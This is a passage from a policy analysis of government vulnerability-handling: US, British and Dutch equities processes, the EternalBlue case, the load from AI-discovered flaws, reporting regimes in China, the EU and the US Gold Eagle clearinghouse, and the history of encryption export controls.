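American officials have said for years that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It did not say how many flaws this was, or how long it had used them before telling anyone.

The first count of disclosed vulnerabilities became public in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden released the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws it had decided in an earlier year to keep secret. The office could not say how many the makers had since patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect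 that information.

The figures do not include how many flaws the board considered or kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from them. They also omit how long the government held the ten older flaws and why it eventually disclosed them. If it did so because other hackers had found them, that would be rare evidence of others rediscovering flaws that a government holds. The law requires similar public figures going back to 2018, but when Zetter wrote, the office had released only those for 2023.

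A government can also report a high disclosure rate while initially keeping many flaws secret. Suppose it reviews 43 new flaws a year, discloses 29 immediately and keeps 14. If it later discloses 10 of those 14, it can truthfully report that it discloses 91% of flaws, although it initially kept a third of them. The 29 and the 10 match the 2023 report, but the other numbers are invented. A simple percentage also gives a flaw in an obscure program the same weight as one that affects every iPhone.

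A new administration can also change most of the process, because it is presidential policy and Congress has put only the reporting duties into law. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and former strategist at CISA, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

### Britain and the Netherlands

GCHQ published an account of its own equities process in November 2018. The process also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first, and harder cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's civilian cyber defence agency. The NCSC's chief executive heads a committee that oversees the process. Britain reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

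On paper this gives defenders a stronger position than in the United States, where the NSA runs the secretariat. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and other government departments join the board only when needed, whereas several civilian departments have permanent seats on the American board. However, since 2022 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees official surveillance from outside the agencies, has had a statutory duty to monitor the British process.

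The British exceptions also differ. GCHQ does not normally review a flaw that an allied agency has already put through a similar process, or one in software that its maker no longer supports. Exempting unsupported software makes sense if nobody is left to write a patch, but hospitals and factories often run such software for years. If they knew about the flaw, they could sometimes protect themselves by disconnecting a machine.

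Under a Dutch law in force since 2019, when police use an unknown flaw, the prosecutor must inform the maker and can delay doing so only with a judge's approval and for a weighty investigative reason. This is a stronger outside check than the American or British process has, but it does not cover the intelligence services. Like the American process, it is also weaker when police buy their tools. Dutch inspectors found that police relied heavily on commercial hacking software whose suppliers kept its workings secret, and police cannot report a flaw that the supplier has not revealed.

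### EternalBlue

The best-known example used to argue for disclosing more flaws is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that other states used in two worldwide attacks in 2017. It exploited a flaw in an old version of SMB, the system Windows computers use to share files. The flaw was a buffer overflow, like the one in FreeBSD. The victim did not have to click on anything, so a program carrying the exploit could spread from computer to computer on its own.

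Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One compared it to fishing with dynamite. They recalled the agency discussing whether the flaw was so dangerous that it should tell Microsoft. The NSA began using EternalBlue in the years when, by Daniel's account, it alone reviewed the flaws it found, so other agencies may have had no say in the original decision not to disclose it.

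The NSA lost exclusive control of its tools gradually. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese spying group had been using some related NSA tools by March 2016, perhaps after capturing them during an NSA attack. The Shadow Brokers appeared that August and began leaking some of the agency's tools and offering others for sale. The public still doesn't know who they were or how they got the tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

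WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 59 days after the patch, encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address that turned out to stop it from spreading. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the British government later put the health service's costs at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

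NotPetya followed on June 27. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military, which had hidden it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It soon spread to international companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the data. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

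Earlier disclosure would probably have prevented much of this. A patch in 2012 would have had five years to reach the world's computers. It would also have reached Windows XP through ordinary updates, which Microsoft ended in 2014. In 2017, most XP users couldn't get a patch until WannaCry had started.

The case also shows that a board reviewing flaws one at a time might correctly judge each one safe to keep and still create a dangerous stockpile. Unlike rediscovery, which exposes flaws one by one, a theft can expose the entire collection in one day. The Washington Times (2017) connected the charter's publication later that year to concern about this kind of loss.

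Slow patching was just as necessary for the disaster. England's health service had told hospitals about the patch in March and April, but many had not installed it when WannaCry struck. By the time of NotPetya, the patch had been available for 105 days and WannaCry had been headline news for six weeks. NotPetya could also steal login details and use them to enter patched computers, so EternalBlue did not cause all of the $10 billion in damage.

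Both agencies have since disclosed flaws that would have been valuable for spying. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that, like EternalBlue, could have let an attack spread by itself. In January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a flaw that let attackers fake the digital certificates Windows uses to decide what to trust. These cases show that the reviews can put defence first, but the agencies chose which examples to publicise.

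### Reviewing thousands of flaws

Finding vulnerabilities with AI would add far more cases to a process that produced 39 disclosures in 2023. By late May 2026, about 50 Project Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Luta Security, which Moussouris founded. The NSA could find a similar number with a similar model, and according to one Lawfare commentary, the NSA and Cyber Command need such tools.

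If agencies submitted 10,000 flaws in a year, each board member would have to respond to about 40 per working day. Even if the agencies agreed on 95% of them, the board would have 500 disputes to settle, or about 42 at each monthly meeting. At ten minutes per dispute, each meeting would take seven hours. A determined board could manage this, but the specialists who prepare the cases probably could not keep up. They would have to work out who uses each product and how badly an attack could hurt those users, which Moussouris considers hard even for one flaw.

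Yearly reviews would also be too slow if AI made rediscovery much more common. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, few retained flaws become public before the board reviews them again. If the yearly rate rose to 60%, the board would have to meet about every 23 days to keep the risk between reviews the same.

Judging flaws separately also becomes less reliable, because attackers combine them and AI models can search for useful combinations. Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) warns that ordinary severity scores can miss several minor flaws that together allow a serious break-in. A board could make the same mistake if it approved keeping each minor flaw secret in a separate decision.

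Disclosure may also do less good if the maker already has more reports than it can handle. In a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, a Microsoft manager said that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April 2026 alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within organisations. A government disclosure would add to that backlog, so the agency could help more by supplying a tested patch or by telling the maker which flaws hostile hackers are already using.

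Some evidence suggests that the rise in reported flaws is less dangerous than it looks. In Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, said that the number of publicly recorded flaws had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited had not grown year over year. He also wondered why more of Glasswing's findings had not appeared in public records. Delayed publication could explain part of this, and the count of exploited flaws misses the most secretive spying because it includes only detected attacks. Even so, if most new findings are of little use to attackers, agencies do not need a long debate about each one.

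The review could handle that volume if disclosure were automatic. Agencies would report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker unless they asked within a few days to keep it. The board would then review only these requests, and each permission to keep a flaw could expire after a month or two. The charter already favours disclosure, so this would mainly change who has to do the work. Agencies could still avoid disclosure by buying flaws under non-disclosure agreements, unless the government closed that exemption.

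### When a company's model finds the flaw

The charter predates AI systems that can search for flaws on their own. Its test of whether a flaw is "newly discovered" depends on the government finding or learning of it, not on which tool found it. The charter's definitions give the following results in four likely situations.

| Who finds the flaw, and who knows | Would the American review cover it? |
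|---|---|
| NSA staff find it with a company's model | Probably, because the model is a tool |
| A contractor finds it for an agency | Yes, unless a non-disclosure agreement applies |
| An AI company tells the government before the maker | Probably, unless an agreement restricts disclosure |
| An AI company has told the maker, but no patch exists | Probably not |

If an NSA employee runs Mythos Preview on a program and confirms a flaw, the government seems to have discovered it, just as it would have with an older testing tool. It is less clear when discovery happens. A scan might produce 1,000 candidate flaws, of which staff check only the 50 most promising. The government arguably holds the other 950, but it does not yet know which are real. An agency could avoid many reviews by leaving its candidates unchecked until it needed them.

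The last row of the table is more worrying. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known, and therefore exempt from review, once its maker knows about it, even if the public has heard nothing and no patch exists. This mattered little when makers had few unpatched reports, but by November 2026 about 4,500 of Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers had not yet led to a patch. An agency that learned the details of one of these flaws could apparently use it until it was patched, without asking the board.

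This could matter in practice as companies share more of their findings with the government. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, is taking part in a new federal clearinghouse for flaws. A simple rule could close the gap by requiring agencies to submit any unpatched flaw they want to exploit, whoever found it.

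An agency that could find new flaws on demand might also keep none in reserve. If it reported each flaw to the maker after using it, its disclosure rate would be close to 100%, but it could still break in when it wanted. The equities process regulates known flaws and barely covers the ability to find new ones.

### Proposals for reform

Several people with experience of government hacking policy called for changes in 2026. Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will find so many flaws that the United States needs a different process for deciding which ones to keep for offensive operations. Daniel's support for change carries particular weight because Daniel was the president's cybersecurity adviser when the White House tried to make the existing process work.

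Melissa Hathaway, who led a review of national cyber policy for President Obama in 2009, is more concerned with repair. Her article, whose abstract Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, examines the growing tension between offensive and defensive interests in cyberspace. She wants governments, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally, organise large-scale patching and invest in automated repair.

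According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, Hathaway estimates that malicious users of AI will find the same flaws in 12 to 24 months, but doesn't explain the estimate. Another reader, Clive Robinson, objected that AI is mostly clearing a backlog of familiar mistakes, so the workload should soon fall. If he is right, the review may need a few years of extra staff more than it needs a permanent redesign, though a steady supply of new flaws could keep the workload high.

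At a White House consultation in June, the security company Rapid7 asked the government to update the equities process, fund the public databases that record flaws, and give CISA clear leadership. It also wants independent checks on what AI companies claim their models can do. Rapid7 sells products for managing vulnerabilities, so it could gain from some of these changes.

AI companies have started making similar decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, and former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer discuss Project Glasswing as an attempt at a private version of the equities process. Anthropic decides which defenders get the model first and when to publish details of a flaw. It has no spying mission that would benefit from keeping flaws open, but it has commercial interests and answers to no public board.

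The American government does not appear to have published a revised charter in response to any of this. The administration could change the policy without announcing it publicly, though it would have to notify the intelligence committees in Congress.

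## Rules that send newly found flaws to the state first

An equities review covers flaws that a government's own agencies have found or bought. A government can also learn about flaws that others find, by ordering companies to report them or offering to help with repairs. It then has some time to exploit a flaw before most users have a patch, even if the maker fixes it promptly.

China has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry since 2021. Since September 2026, the European Union has required reports of flaws that attackers are already using. In July 2026, the United States opened a voluntary clearinghouse, which receives reports of flaws from many finders and coordinates checking and repair.

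### How the head start arises

The FreeBSD overflow shows how much time such a rule can give a state. FreeBSD patched the flaw a week after Anthropic reported it. The table combines the real dates with a hypothetical duty to tell the government within two days and a hypothetical user who takes 30 days to install the patch.

| Date | Event | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | The finder tells the maker | Nothing yet |
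| March 21 | The maker tells the government | Start writing an exploit |
| March 26 | The maker releases a patch | Attack users without the patch, as others now can |
| April 25 | The slow user installs the patch | No longer attack that user through this flaw |

In RAND's data from before 2017, the median exploit took 22 days to build. An agency working at that speed would finish on April 12, well after the patch, and would have 13 days left to attack the slow user. An agency whose AI model could build the exploit in a day would finish on March 22, four days before anyone had a patch and 34 days before the slow user was safe. A short head start is therefore much more useful now than when exploits took weeks to write and it made little difference.

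FreeBSD's one-week repair was also quick. If it had taken 90 days, the faster agency would have had 87 days before any patch existed. Long waits have become common as AI models find more flaws than maintainers can fix.

Faster repairs and automatic updates shorten the state's head start. A government can also shorten it by asking for reports only after a patch exists, or by not requiring technical details until then. Leaving out details helps less than it used to, because an agency with a good model would know where to search from a report that names only the product and the faulty component.

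Other attackers often exploit flaws early too. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits, in which the share with an exploit at or before disclosure rose from 19% in 2018 to 54% in 2025. These figures leave out the many flaws that nobody exploits. But for the flaws that attackers do want, telling defenders early can be worth some risk, because defenders who wait for a patch may be exposed to an attack that has already begun.

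### China's two-day rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not it has a patch. The ministry then passes the information to a police-run centre and to the national computer emergency response team.

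Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. The two-day deadline for reporting flaws to the ministry applies only to makers, although The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) applies it to every flaw discovered in China. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can still tell Microsoft. But foreign companies that sell software in China must also report flaws, so the ministry may learn about flaws in products that the rest of the world uses.

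The authorities expect companies to take the duty seriously. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs. Security researchers in most countries would consider this good practice. The following month the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

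The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes an Atlantic Council report that found that Chinese authorities share the reported flaws with state-sponsored hackers. Microsoft reported in November 2022 that Chinese groups had used more zero-days during the first year of the reporting rules, and judged the rules a likely reason.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, also collects flaws directly. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes a separate national database that the ministry manages. Researchers and companies that submit flaws to it are offered money, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts. There would be little need for an intelligence service to run the database if its only purpose were to warn the public.

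This makes it likely that Chinese intelligence benefits, but it doesn't show how much. Microsoft could see more attacks without being able to see where the attackers got each flaw, and they may have found some themselves or bought them. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers, goes too far in saying China has complete control over newly discovered flaws, since people outside China find many of the same ones. Better evidence would trace one flaw from a company's mandatory report to a Chinese attack before the patch was released.

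The rules could also weaken security by discouraging researchers from reporting flaws to foreign companies. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) looked for this effect in reports to Microsoft and the open-source software maker Red Hat, and some of its tests found none. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether China is withholding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, considered whether China had begun withholding flaws in Chinese products after the project started, but could look only for indirect signs, such as changes in when flaws appeared and who published them. Some flaws appear only in China's national database, so foreign users who follow the international lists could miss them.

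China's system gives the state an unusual interest in AI code hardening. When a Chinese company scans its products with AI, it reports every flaw it finds to the ministry. An agency that receives these reports benefits from more bug-finding, as long as it learns of each flaw early enough to use it. It would have more reason to oppose safer languages and machine-checked proofs, which produce no reports.

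### Europe's duty to report attacks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts, from apps to robot lawnmowers. Its reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market. The trigger is much narrower than China's, because a maker must report a flaw only when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has exploited it. Makers must also report severe security incidents.

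According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, and a fuller notice with an initial assessment within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. From December 2027, organisations that look after open-source projects will have the same duty, to the extent that they help develop commercial products.

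The maker files its reports on a single online platform that ENISA runs. Each report goes to ENISA and to one national response team, usually in the country where the maker has its main EU base. That team tells its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, and can share some information with the regulators who enforce the act.

The FreeBSD overflow would not have triggered any of these reporting requirements, because nobody had evidence of an attack. The same is true of most flaws that AI models find. Requiring reports only when there is evidence of an attack keeps their number manageable and prevents governments from receiving the most valuable kind of secret, a flaw that no attacker is known to have.

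If a rival state is exploiting a reported flaw, an intelligence agency may be able to copy the method and use it against others before a patch arrives. In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that it would give many government bodies access to a live collection of unpatched flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse and hackers could steal. They also feared that the law would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to makers. They wanted it to ban the use of reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive operations, and to have makers report flaws only once a fix was public.

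Lawmakers addressed some of these concerns. The duty does not cover flaws that researchers exploit in good-faith testing. In exceptional circumstances, the national team that receives a report can delay passing it on or withhold it from other countries. It can do this if attackers have used the flaw only in its own country, if sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or if spreading the details would create a serious and immediate risk. When a maker claims such circumstances in its 72-hour notice, ENISA at first receives only part of the information. The European Commission set more detailed conditions for these delays in December 2025.

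These safeguards mean fewer governments read a report early, but the first government still gets it, possibly before a patch exists. The law kept the 24-hour deadline and does not expressly ban offensive use. A government could also invoke the exception for essential interests and leave defenders in neighbouring countries unaware of an attack. It could not use the exception to keep a flaw open indefinitely, because the maker would still know about the flaw and could fix it.

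Mayoral-Vilches, who works at a robotics security company that develops AI security agents, criticises the law from the opposite side. Automated attacks may be so constant that nearly every product has evidence of exploitation, or so hard to detect that makers have no evidence at all. If they are constant, makers will have to report far more, and governments will receive many more usable flaws. The platform is not ready for that many reports, since ENISA has not yet provided a way to submit them automatically and makers have to enter each one by hand.

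### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators who volunteered. The Treasury had to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, as well as the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. The clearinghouse's tasks are to coordinate scanning, find and check flaws, decide which are urgent, and help distribute patches.

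The White House (2026) announced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on July 14, when it was already receiving reports. The White House describes it as purely defensive, with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, among the participants. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that a senior official told reporters the search for flaws would also use commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

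The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA. At the launch, SC Media noted that the administration had not named an agency to oversee daily operations. The Treasury is an odd choice for a job that CISA already did, but it makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos (Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

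*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Gold Eagle collects AI-generated reports in bulk and sends selected ones to an older platform called VINCE. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has used VINCE since 2020 to put finders in touch with software makers. CISA described the same order in August, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Gold Eagle checks submissions and removes duplicates, and those that meet the standard for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE. The government has explained so little about the process that another law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, describes reports going the other way, from VINCE to Gold Eagle.

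It is even harder to establish who can read a submission. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official who described a team of industry and government engineers sorting and fixing flaws, and who said Gold Eagle was still building a way to distribute them without leaks. Private groups also take part, including WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water companies and described its involvement in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. As of July 29, the administration had published no guidance on data sharing or confidentiality, according to K&L Gates.

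The NSA could learn of submissions in several ways. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director about forming the clearinghouse, but leaves unclear whether NSA staff can read individual reports. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which takes part in Gold Eagle and sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE. K&L Gates notes that research centres of this type must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which could conflict with companies' expectations of confidentiality. None of this shows that the NSA is using Gold Eagle to find targets. Inside Privacy reported that the day after the launch, the NSA joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing advice on how companies should handle reports of flaws.

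Neither the order nor the launch statement bars agencies from exploiting what they learn through Gold Eagle, and neither requires an equities review. The existing review process would often not apply, because its charter exempts flaws that the maker already knows about.

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, may limit what agencies can do with these flaws. It protects companies that share information about threats and flaws with the government, and it restricts agencies' use of that information mostly to protecting computer systems and investigating certain serious crimes. Hacking a foreign ministry would be hard to fit into that list. But K&L Gates warns that a submission through a university platform may not count as sharing with the government under the act. Congress had also extended the act only to September 30, 2026, after several short lapses. CISA's *Coordinated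 Vulnerability Disclosure Program* notes that CISA has a separate power to receive information about flaws "for a cybersecurity purpose", but this describes why CISA may collect the information and doesn't clearly limit an agency that receives it later.

Companies deciding whether to take part seem to worry more about lawsuits than about spies. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a lawyer's warning that submitting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or legal claims. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, makes a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. He expects companies to hesitate most over flaws that have no fix yet, which would also be the most useful to a hacking agency. A clear ban on offensive use of submitted flaws would not weaken the defensive programme and might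 persuade some companies to take part.

### How the three systems compare

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Makers must report | Makers must report | Voluntary |
| Flaws covered | Any in the maker's products | Those that attackers are exploiting | Any, mainly those found with AI |
| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | None |
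| Recipients | Industry ministry, then police and the national response team | A national response team and ENISA, then other countries' teams | Gold Eagle, then VINCE for selected reports |
| Limits on state use | None specific to offensive use | No express ban, but some limits on sharing | None specific to Gold Eagle, though the 2015 act may apply |

The European deadline is the shortest, but China's rule is far more useful to a state because it covers flaws that no attacker has found. Gold Eagle could eventually receive reports of many such flaws if AI companies send it their findings. The companies can refuse or tell the maker first, which leaves the government with a smaller head start or none.

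A government with no hackers of its own would still have good reasons to set up a system like the European one or Gold Eagle. It might also want China's reporting duty, to make sure that companies fix their products. It would have much less reason to let an intelligence service run a national database of flaws, as China does. Of the three systems, only China's shows substantial evidence of an offensive purpose, and even there the state collects flaws more than it prevents their repair.

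### The case for central coordination

Gold Eagle's defenders first point to the problem of duplicate reports. Suppose 20 companies scan the same open-source library with the same AI model, and each finds the same 50 flaws. The maintainers receive 1,000 reports. At half an hour each, reading them takes 500 hours, while a single list without duplicates would take 25. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a well-run clearinghouse could provide real value by checking reports, merging duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected.

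Moussouris expects less from its attempt to coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. A more realistic aim would be to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks there is also less need to check reports, since companies have become better at separating real flaws from a model's mistakes.

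Lorenc sees a stronger case for telling people which patches matter and what to do about them. The makers of many commercial products have never documented the open-source code in them, so a flaw in one component can affect companies that do not know they use it. After the Log4j flaw became public, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software. A government also knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a water company which of several hundred patches to install first. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein.

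These benefits depend on having enough staff. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre behind VINCE lacks the money for enough analysts, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. Without more staff, reports could wait weeks or months for review. If the finder has told only the clearinghouse, the government would know about the flaw during that wait but the maker would not. A slow defensive programme could therefore unintentionally give hacking agencies a longer head start than a two-day rule would.

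A central collection of unpatched flaws is also worth stealing. Moussouris argues that a hacker would have little reason to break into more than a thousand separate projects and companies if one database held all their flaws. The Shadow Brokers leak showed what can happen when a government loses such a collection, although the NSA's collection contained finished attack tools, and most of Gold Eagle's reports would need further work before they could be used in an attack.

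Private groups offer an alternative that gives the state no early access. IBM and Red Hat have started a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has created Akrites, and Chainguard has created Athena. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. He would rather the government rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump, than put the Treasury in charge of something new. But private groups know less than the state about what foreign hackers are planning, and a small town's water company may not belong to any of them.

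Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now so that people can later judge whether Gold Eagle helped. The same records could measure the state's head start. After each flaw is patched, the clearinghouse could publish the dates when it received the report, when it told the maker and when the fix was released, and list the agencies that had access in between.

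## Export controls on encryption and security tools

Besides using reporting rules to learn what defenders find, a state can use export controls to keep them from getting the tools to find it. An export control forbids people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. The United States applied such controls to strong encryption for about fifty years, until 2000, and officials said they wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Governments have rarely admitted so openly that they restricted a defensive technology to protect their own spying.

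In 2013, 41 countries agreed to restrict exports of software that breaks into computers. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also covered people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all its buyers were governments and armies, so American law classified it as a munition. It remained classified that way long after banks and software companies needed it too, as Diffie and Landau describe in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005).

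Selling a munition abroad was slow. A company usually needed the State Department's approval for each foreign customer, and the department took advice from the NSA. The department had no deadline, and no court could review its decision, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study Congress had requested. The Commerce Department ran a less strict system for goods with both military and civilian uses. It had to decide within 120 days, and by law it had to consider whether foreigners could buy something equivalent elsewhere.

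By the mid-1990s the munitions rules no longer covered several kinds of product. Banks could get encryption of any strength for moving money, and programs that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering were exempt. Mass-market software that kept messages secret was exempt only if its encryption was weak, with secret keys of at most 40 bits. The public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key could have at most 512 bits.

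The NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on the 40-bit limit in 1992. The National Research Council's committee looked for a technical analysis behind the limit but found none, and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

### How much protection 40 bits gave

A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker with no faster method can try them all.

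In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for a key this way with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, testing all 1.1 trillion keys takes about 15 days. The student found the right key after 8 days, close to the average, which is halfway through the search. The table applies the same speed to longer keys.

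| Key length | Possible keys | Time for one such computer to try them all | Time for a billion of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | About a thousandth of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | About 2,750 years | 87 seconds |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.3 × 10^16 years, nearly a million times the age of the universe |

The 512-bit limit is on a different scale. To break a key in RSA, the most common public-key system of the time, an attacker has to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a number in the key. This is much easier than trying every possible value, so a 512-bit public key is weak despite its length.

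Even 40-bit encryption would have seriously hampered the NSA's mass collection if it had covered just a few percent of the world's traffic. Interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which is impossible when a message takes days to break. Yet 40-bit encryption was too weak to protect a company's product plans from a patient rival. Diffie and Landau therefore think the compromise can hardly have pleased either side.

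### Why Americans got the weak version too

No law limited the encryption that Americans could buy at home. But American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and a second version of a product meant extra marketing, manufacturing and customer support for years. Many companies therefore shipped a single version that they could export.

Netscape, whose browser was then among the most popular, made two versions. The boxed version sold in American shops had 128-bit encryption, while the one on the internet had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it. Downloading was easier, so most American users had the weak version. Microsoft got permission to export Windows NT 4 and shipped it everywhere with a 40-bit module, which users could replace with a stronger one if they knew how and took the trouble.

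The controls also weakened security features they were not supposed to cover. Programs that check who is logging in to a network, such as Kerberos, were exempt. But Kerberos could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the parts the login checks needed. One company told the National Research Council that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including identity checks, because it expected trouble with export licences.

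It is hard to say how far the government intended these effects at home. Diffie and Landau argue that by the 1990s the controls mattered at least as much for the American market as for foreign ones. The National Research Council attributes the weak domestic products to companies' business decisions, but it also lists the policy's two main purposes as influencing commercial encryption and delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to many messages and wanted to postpone that loss.

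### PGP and Bernstein

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Its keys were much longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation.

MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The typeface was easy to scan, so anyone abroad could buy the book and rebuild the program. The government did not challenge the publication. Its export rules covered source code on a disk but not on paper, although it reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

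Daniel Bernstein challenged this distinction in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it for other researchers. The State Department replied that the program was a munition and that even the academic paper about it needed a licence. It later dropped its claim over the paper. The lawsuit began in February 1995, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, although Diffie and Landau date it to 1996.

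Bernstein won in the trial court and again on appeal. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held, by two judges to one, that source code can express ideas and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. Officials could refuse a licence on the vague ground of national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. The opinion called source code "text intended for human understanding, albeit in a specialized language", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

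This victory is a weaker precedent than people often assume. In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000 without a new ruling. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules but lost in 2003, when the trial judge decided that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

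### From the 1996 transfer to the 2000 rules

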